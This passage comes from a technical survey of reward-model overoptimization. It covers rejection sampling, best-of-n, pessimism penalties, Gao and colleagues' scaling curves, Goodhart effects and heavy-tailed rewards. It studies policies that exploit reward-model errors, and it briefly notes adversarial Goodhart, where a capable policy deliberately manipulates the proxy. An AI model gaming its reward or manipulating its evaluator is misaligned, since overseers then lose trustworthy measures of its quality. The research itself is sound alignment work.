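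If the current image is the second output of the three-output example and the generator proposes the first, the first replaces it 29% of the time. The chain starts from the data distribution, and with exact ratios, each round leaves that distribution unchanged. More rounds make it more likely that a generated image has replaced the real one, but they don't make the sampler favor high-scoring outputs more strongly. Best-of-640, by contrast, would almost never return the first output.

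The method needs accurate ratios, and Turner and colleagues found that raw discriminators don't provide them. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images it scores at 0.7 are real. Turner and colleagues measured calibration with a statistic that should stay between −3.35 and 3.35 over 60 rounds of testing if the classifier is calibrated. For one discriminator, it ranged from −77.57 to 48.98. After they fitted a simple correction curve on held-out real and generated images, it ranged from −2.91 to 3.60.

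On CIFAR-10, the Inception Score of a standard convolutional GAN rose from 2.88 to 2.98 with rejection sampling and to 3.11 with the Metropolis-Hastings method. Calibrating the discriminator's scores raised these results to 3.07 and 3.38. On the grid of 25 clusters, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from an even spread was about five times smaller with the Metropolis-Hastings method than with rejection sampling. Turner and colleagues also had people label 16 faces from a stronger GAN as warped or acceptable. Their Metropolis-Hastings method replaced five warped faces with acceptable ones and made none worse, though the sample is very small.

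Other researchers built on the idea. *Metropolis-Hastings view on variational inference and adversarial training* (2018) reports improvements for four kinds of GAN, though two, BigGAN and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, first needed the discriminator's last layer retrained to estimate the density ratio. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) lists several later methods and notes that sampling with them takes a lot of computation. *Implicit Variational Rejection Sampling* (2026) uses a discriminator's density ratio as the acceptance rule in a different statistical problem, and again finds that the discriminator's accuracy is crucial.

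### Best-of-n and its KL formula

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it requires no $M$, calibration or density ratio. In the three-output example, it returns the first output only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $0.7^n$. The second and third outputs tie for the highest score, and the table assumes that best-of-n breaks ties at random.

| Method | Resulting distribution | Misplaced probability |
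|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | (0.700, 0.200, 0.100) | 0.300 |
| Rejection sampling, $M = 2$ | (0.400, 0.400, 0.200) | 0 |
| Best of 3 | (0.343, 0.438, 0.219) | 0.057 |
| Best of 4 | (0.240, 0.507, 0.253) | 0.160 |
| Best of 16 | (0.003, 0.664, 0.332) | 0.397 |

Best-of-n comes closest to the data distribution at n = 3, but someone with only the scores couldn't know that. From 16,000 draws, rejection sampling would give about 8,000 samples in the correct proportions. Best-of-16 would return 1,000 outputs from the same number of draws and would almost eliminate an output that makes up 40% of the data.

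Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n has moved from the starting model with the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the starting model can be derived by ranking all possible responses by score. For a given response, $u$ is the share of the starting model's output that ranks below it. If every response has a tiny probability, $u$ is evenly spread between 0 and 1 for a single draw, and its density for the highest of $n$ draws is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-$n$ draws, which is $\log n$ plus $n-1$ times the average of $\log u$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

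| $n$ | KL by the formula, in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

For large $n$, each additional nat of KL divergence from the base policy takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute long before it can move as far from that policy as reinforcement learning can.

Stiennon and colleagues treated the formula as exact, as did Gao and colleagues. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It is therefore almost exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ draws. With $n = 16$ and no response more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. With $n = 60{,}000$, guaranteeing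 an error below 0.1 nats would require that no response be more likely than about one in 100 billion.

This condition can hold for long responses but not for short answers. In Beirami and colleagues' example of two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In the three-output example, best-of-16 has a true divergence of 1.18 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. They also show that best-of-n wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons with single draws from the starting model, as judged by the score itself. Best-of-4 can therefore win up to 80% of the time, which helps explain why developers like the method.

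### Why a reward model can't be used the same way

Azadi and colleagues suggested that a human would be an ideal critic for rejection sampling. Human judgments of whether an image is real could supply a density ratio, but judgments of which of two images is better could not. A reward model has the same limitation, because its scores reflect only which responses labelers prefer. For example, knowing that labelers prefer a joke about cats to a joke about dogs 60% of the time doesn't determine what share of the model's jokes should be about cats.

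Calibrating the reward model doesn't solve this. Turner and colleagues could calibrate a discriminator because they had held-out images labeled real or generated. A developer can also calibrate a reward model on held-out comparisons, so that a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred. But the calibrated scores would still describe preferences, not how often each response should appear.

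To use rejection sampling with a reward model, a developer must therefore choose the target distribution instead of estimating it from data. The obvious choice is the optimum of the KL-penalized RLHF objective, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ up to a constant. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, draw responses from the supervised model and keep each one with probability

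$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the candidates they haven't yet accepted. If the reward is an ideal discriminator's raw score and $\beta = 1$, this is discriminator rejection sampling. At $\beta = 0.5$, the three-output example gives (0.16, 0.56, 0.28), which is the optimum that RLHF would reach with the same frozen score.

Liu and colleagues prove that accepted responses follow the target distribution as the number of candidates goes to infinity. The method accepts every response when $\beta$ is very large, and only the highest-scoring responses as $\beta$ approaches zero. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), RLHF developers usually use "rejection sampling" to mean selecting the highest-scoring responses and then fine-tuning on them. The shared name is misleading because this version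 has no target distribution other than the top scores.

Liu and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt, kept 8, used the reward model to label the better response in each pair, and trained a new policy on the labeled pairs. They compared this method with DPO on the original human comparisons, and with using 8 responses chosen without regard to reward. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts. The three middle columns give percentage win rates against reference summaries.

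| Source of training pairs | Reward model used in training | Gold reward model | Language model as judge | Human raters' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human comparisons | 84.4 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 21% |
| Ordinary samples | 88.6 | 78.1 | 69.0 | 10% |
| Rejection sampling | 92.4 | 82.2 | 71.9 | 48% |

Rejection sampling did best on every measure. The gold reward model's scores are weak evidence by themselves, since it learned from the same comparisons as the other reward model and may share its errors. The human ratings also disagree with the automatic ones about second place. Of the four values of $\beta$ tested in the sampling step (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the best results, so selecting only the highest-scoring samples ($\beta = 0$) was not the best choice even as measured by the reward model.

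### Inference-time pessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025; not the R3GAN team) describes two drawbacks of aiming for the KL-penalized optimum. Rejection sampling may need around $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$ draws, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards. With a range of one point and $\beta = 0.05$, that is nearly 500 million draws. And for some reward models, no value of $\beta$ gives the best achievable guarantee.

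Their analysis asks how much true reward a method loses compared with some good policy $\pi^*$. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's typical error (root mean square) on the starting model's own responses. Let $C$ be the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the good policy's responses, so that $C$ is large if the starting model rarely produces what the good policy does. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss of best-of-n is at most

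$$\frac{C}{n} + \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good response, which reduces the first term, but also a badly overrated one, which increases the second. If $C = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, both terms are 0.1 at $n = 100$. At $n = 10{,}000$ the second term is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the true loss, not just the bound, grows like $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$.

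Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. The resulting optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's probability now rises in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. The algorithm draws $N$ responses, uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$, and then runs rejection sampling towards this distribution. It needs roughly $R_{\max}/\beta$ draws, which is 20 in the case that took nearly 500 million.

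With the best $\beta$, the loss is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{C}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In the numerical example, this bound is 0.03, compared with about 0.19 for best-of-n with the best $n$, about 160. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows, so a developer can use as much computation as is available. But choosing the best $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\epsilon$, which developers normally don't.

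The experiments support the claim about stability better than the claim about quality. With a small reward model and 8,192 samples, best-of-n made the Phi-3-Mini language model 5.61% less accurate than a single draw on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while pessimism made it 0.87% more accurate. With the largest of the four reward models, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.12% and pessimism by 12.44%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best value of $\beta$ for pessimism but a fixed, very large $n$ for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues suggest that their tests were too easy for best-of-n because every answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen $n$ is nearly optimal in that case.

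*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes part of this analysis, which Block also co-wrote. Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the reward model's squared error but doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model by how often it ranks two ordinary responses wrongly, and the result by how often it beats a response from the starting model. By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse. Too large an $n$ still leads to exploitation. To prevent this, they propose a different penalty, which applies only to the part of a response's probability that exceeds $M$ times its probability under the starting model. They prove that this method is optimal and doesn't get worse with more samples.

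### How an error affects each method

Suppose again that the critic in the three-output example overrates the third output by one point.

| Method | With exact scores | With the third output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.30, 0.40) |
| Chi-squared pessimism, $\beta = 1$ | (0.44, 0.38, 0.19) | (0.37, 0.36, 0.28) |
| Best of 4 | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.42, 0.34) |
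| Best of 16 | (0.003, 0.66, 0.33) | (0.003, 0.18, 0.81) |

The damage to rejection sampling depends on the size of the error, and an error of 0.01 points would barely change the result. Best-of-16, however, returns the third output 81% of the time whether the error is 0.01 points or 100, because any lead breaks the tie. The error also slows rejection sampling, because the overrated output raises $M$ from 2 to 5.4 and the method then keeps only a quarter of its draws.

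Errors of scale have the opposite effect. If the discriminator doubles every raw score, the ranking stays the same and best-of-n returns the same results, but rejection sampling now samples from the wrong distribution, giving (0.16, 0.56, 0.28). This is why calibration mattered so much to Turner and colleagues, and why best-of-n doesn't need it.

A language model has many more possible responses, so rare errors matter more. In the earlier case, one response in 10,000 has a strange feature, the reward model overrates that response by one point, and all other responses have equal scores.

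| Method | Share of strange responses |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01% |
| Best of 16 | 0.16% |
| Best of 1,000 | 9.5% |
| Best of 60,000 | 99.8% |
| Rejection sampling to the KL optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | 69% |
| Chi-squared pessimism, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.11% |

Best-of-n can't make any response more than $n$ times as common as it was, however large the error, so a small $n$ protects against rare errors. The KL-penalized target has no such cap. If the error were two points instead of one, strange responses would make up more than 99.99% of the KL-penalized output but only 0.21% under chi-squared pessimism, though the two penalties use $\beta$ differently, so equal values don't mean equal strength. With a fixed target, extra sampling does no further harm, but the target itself can be bad.

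The cap applies equally to rare responses that deserve their high scores. An excellent answer that the starting model gives once in 10,000 tries would also reach only 0.11%. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make this criticism of chi-squared pessimism in *From Curiosity to Caution* and propose penalizing unusual responses individually. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary responses. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the response's score. Best-of-n then uses the corrected scores.

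The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a predictor trained only on GSM8K responses. The table gives accuracy in percent at the best $n$ and at $n = 512$. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
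| Prediction error alone (lowest wins) | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The correction reduces the decline but doesn't stop it. The method still picks the highest score, and the prediction network is also frozen and makes its own errors. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the best results came from ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most predictable response. The reward model in these tests was evidently a poor judge of correct reasoning, so the results don't show how much the correction would help a good one.

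## Experiments on frozen reward models: how much optimization they bear

The theory of best-of-n sampling predicts that extra samples help at first and then do harm, but not where the turning point lies for a particular reward model. Gao and colleagues measured the turning point with a gold reward model in place of human judges, because enough human judgments would have cost too much.

### A reward model in place of people

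Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then froze each proxy and optimized a GPT-3-series policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against it using PPO or best-of-n. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's limit on the size of each update constrained the policy.

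Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples drawn | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
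| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score moves up and down as the proxy score rises, although its average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so its scores are imperfect too.

### Two curves and their peaks

The curves use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is convenient because, in a simple case, the average score grows in proportion to $d$. If a policy's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, the smallest KL divergence that raises their average by $s$ is $s^2/2$ nats, achieved by shifting the whole distribution by $s$.

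Gold scores don't keep growing like this. Gao and colleagues found that they follow one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods and between proxies. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty.

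Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

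For illustration, with made-up coefficients $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which requires about 147 samples. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, also made up, reinforcement learning peaks at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats.

| KL from the start, in nats | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
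| 10 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 20 | −0.42 | 0.90 |
| 50 | Out of reach | 0.77 |
| 100 | Out of reach | 0.39 |

Best-of-n would need more than a billion samples per prompt to reach even 20 nats. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at $e$ (about 2.7) times its own.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and then found that it predicted the gold scores up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which are normally the only scores a developer has.

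Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Lambert puts the difference at about ten times in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course. A policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward, and these changes all add to the KL divergence. A safe KL limit found with best-of-n therefore doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence, the gold scores were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

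### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and tolerated more optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell as they grew. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect because it appears in an exponent. In the illustration, lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises the peak score by 19%.

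Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also found that larger reward models help. They used a newer kind of reward model, a language model called a judge that reads two stories and writes a verdict. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes and used it to label data for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained Qwen3 policies against those smaller judges with online DPO, which repeatedly applies DPO to new pairs of responses from the current policy. Making the judge larger than the policy can still help. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719, a lead that means winning about 79% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale.

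Training on more comparisons also helped, but repeating the same ones didn't. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies trained by Gao and colleagues barely beat chance, whatever their size. At 2,000 comparisons, the held-out loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which took the same number of training steps, lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly improved the gold score.

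This fits the BigGAN finding that training was more stable on a far larger dataset. But the repeated passes didn't cause the harm that repeated photographs can cause to a discriminator. The test was also narrow, because its dataset was barely large enough for the reward models to learn anything.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The greatest possible improvement in average quality is then

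$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The $K$ part follows from the cost of shifting a bell curve. For the other part, $M$ comparisons can contain at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average. According to this model, a developer should let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit wastes some of what the comparisons reveal, and a higher one invites overoptimization.

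Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and also reweighted the same samples to approximate the KL-penalized optimum. The peak gold score grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ increases from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments involved no policy training. The theoretical model also treats every response as independent, so comparisons provide no information about responses outside them, whereas developers train reward models to generalize to new responses.

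Evidence is mixed on whether held-out accuracy is a good way to choose a reward model. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with the same held-out loss withstand best-of-n optimization equally well, whether that loss comes from model size or from the amount of data. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was misleading. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on held-out stories than judges that answered directly, yet the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by the gold judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. In another test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

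### The same hump without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended the curves to methods that have no separate reward model. One such method, DPO, treats the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the starting model's probabilities as an implicit reward. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They used Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score.

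Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its start. In runs with weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted GPT-4's preferences well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these data support the rise and fall but don't show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025) reuses the curve for a related method that has no starting model to measure from, so it replaces $d$ with the average difference in implicit reward between preferred and rejected responses.

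### Does a larger policy exploit the critic more?

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's errors faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, and they call this part of their work a brief exploration.

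In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest models overoptimized most. With DPO, though, the same network provides both the policy and the implicit reward, so enlarging it improves both. This result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of policy size.

Raychev and colleagues found earlier peaks in larger policies, but only with judges that reasoned before answering. Against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the measurements ended, at about step 460. With judges that answered directly, larger policies did better. These peaks don't directly contradict the earlier result, because Raychev and colleagues located them by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. A larger policy may reach the same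 KL divergence in fewer steps. The 8-billion-parameter policy also had the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped training near the peak would still have preferred it.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the overoptimization curves as evidence that reward hacking is a structural instability of learned rewards "under scale". The curves support this claim if "scale" means more optimization against the same reward model, but not if it means model size, because larger reward models tolerated more optimization and the evidence on larger policies is mixed.

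### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any distance from the initial policy, the gold score was about the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to where it started, much like stopping the run early. Brock and colleagues got their best images by stopping early, just before BigGAN's training collapsed. They could see the collapse in the images, but a developer who has only the proxy can't see the gold score fall.

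The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, without a measurable gain in the gold score. This agrees with the theory, because the KL-penalized optimum has the highest possible proxy score for its distance, and exploiting the proxy's errors is one way to reach it. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may depend heavily on training settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

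If a penalty works like early stopping, a strong one can also stop a run too soon. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Their recorded KL values, which are approximate, stayed below 1 nat, so these policies had probably not yet reached the point where further optimization does harm.

### Goodhart effects behind the two coefficients

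To interpret the coefficients, Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant published in 2018. Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on a noisy measurement. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with average zero. Among responses with proxy score $c$, the average gold score is

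$$c\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2. The proxy overestimates the gold score, but a higher proxy score still means a higher average gold score, so this regressional effect alone can't make the gold score rise and then fall. Gao and colleagues connect the effect with $\alpha$. Proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to $d$, and the effect is measured by how far $\alpha$ falls below the slope of that growth.

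Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves the policy to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens or reverses. Padded answers can exploit a reward model this way, as fooling images exploit image classifiers. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$, and therefore the decline in gold scores, mostly to this effect. $\beta$ falls as the proxy gets larger, which they take as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar outputs. This is an interpretation, since no experiment separated the two effects.

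Causal Goodhart involves features that correlate with quality but don't cause it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If apologies just happened to appear in the better training responses, a policy that adds them raises its score without improving its responses. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their curves.

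Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, as a discriminator does when it has memorized its training photographs. An overoptimized policy gets better at its task of raising the proxy score, but that is the wrong task. Lambert therefore calls overoptimization a problem of measurement, not generalization. This describes the policy well, but the reward model does fail to generalize when extremal Goodhart occurs, because it wrongly scores the outputs that the policy has begun to produce. The same curve also predicts that retraining the reward model on those outputs would help.

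### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Suppose the starting policy's chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. With a new policy, one response in 100,000 has a reward above one million, and the rest are like the old policy's. The new policy's average reward is about 15 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003 nats. If the starting policy's rewards instead followed a bell curve with standard deviation one, the same gain would require at least 112 nats. If the enormous rewards are errors, the policy's true quality has hardly changed, because only one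 response in 100,000 is different. As the high rewards become rarer and larger, the KL divergence can approach zero while the average reward grows without limit.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, only one in $10^{18}$ of the starting policy's answers gets a reward above one million. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also proved that if the error and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

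Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. Rewards for ordinary responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. Rewards for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. Neither test rules out rare errors that the search missed.

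Light tails in reward models would not by themselves explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on responses of ordinary quality, so the highest proxy scores come from ordinary responses with large errors, and stronger selection never reaches the excellent ones. Another possibility they mention is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

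Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (not the verbalized sampling team), responded by replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $a > 1$:

$$D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{a}$$

The Rényi divergence of order $a$ approaches the KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1. Because it raises the probability ratio to the power $a$, it heavily penalizes a huge increase in any response's probability, even if the response remains rare. The policy in the example has a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.0003. Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. At order 2, the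 best policy has the same form as inference-time pessimism.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and mostly leveled off. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that real reward models behave like this. They also used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and because Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty. Developers can also avoid the problem by capping the reward, as Kwa and colleagues point out, although a cap hides real differences when the true stakes are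 heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

### What a gold model can miss

All the curves based on a gold reward model rely on the assumption that its score represents quality. Gao and colleagues built their proxies from the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model, and they caution that similarities between reward models might make the synthetic setting differ from the real one. If the gold model and the proxy share errors, the measured peak would come later than the true one.

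Raychev and colleagues found signs of this problem. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line, yet their gold ratings were high. They also used a different, larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It picked the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. The gold judge answers directly, so its ratings may be biased toward policies trained by direct judges.

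The 2022 policies were also weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues didn't expect them to be capable of adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy deliberately manipulates the proxy, and warned that the curves might break down for policies that were capable of it. The later experiments used newer models but didn't test for deliberate manipulation. A developer who fitted a curve to the early part of a run might get no warning of such a breakdown, because the formula only describes a policy that keeps exploiting the reward model in the same gradual way.

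## Experiments that update the reward model while the policy trains

Gao and colleagues measured each curve with a single frozen reward model. They also used the reinforcement learning curve to predict a very large benefit from replacing the reward model several times during a run, each time with one trained on fresh comparisons, but they did not run the experiment. Researchers have since tested updating mostly with discriminators, because a discriminator's labels don't require human annotators.

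### The predicted benefit of refreshing

With one reward model, the gold score at distance $d$ from the starting policy is $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Now split the same distance into $k$ equal stages, and train a new reward model on the current policy's responses before each stage. If every stage follows the curve from its beginning, each one adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

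$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Refreshing therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold score. The new curve peaks where its slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k - \beta$, is zero:

$$d^* = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

The peak's distance and height are both $k$ times what they were with one reward model. The table uses the same made-up coefficients as before, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

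| Stages | Gold score at 20 nats | KL at the peak, in nats | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.90 |
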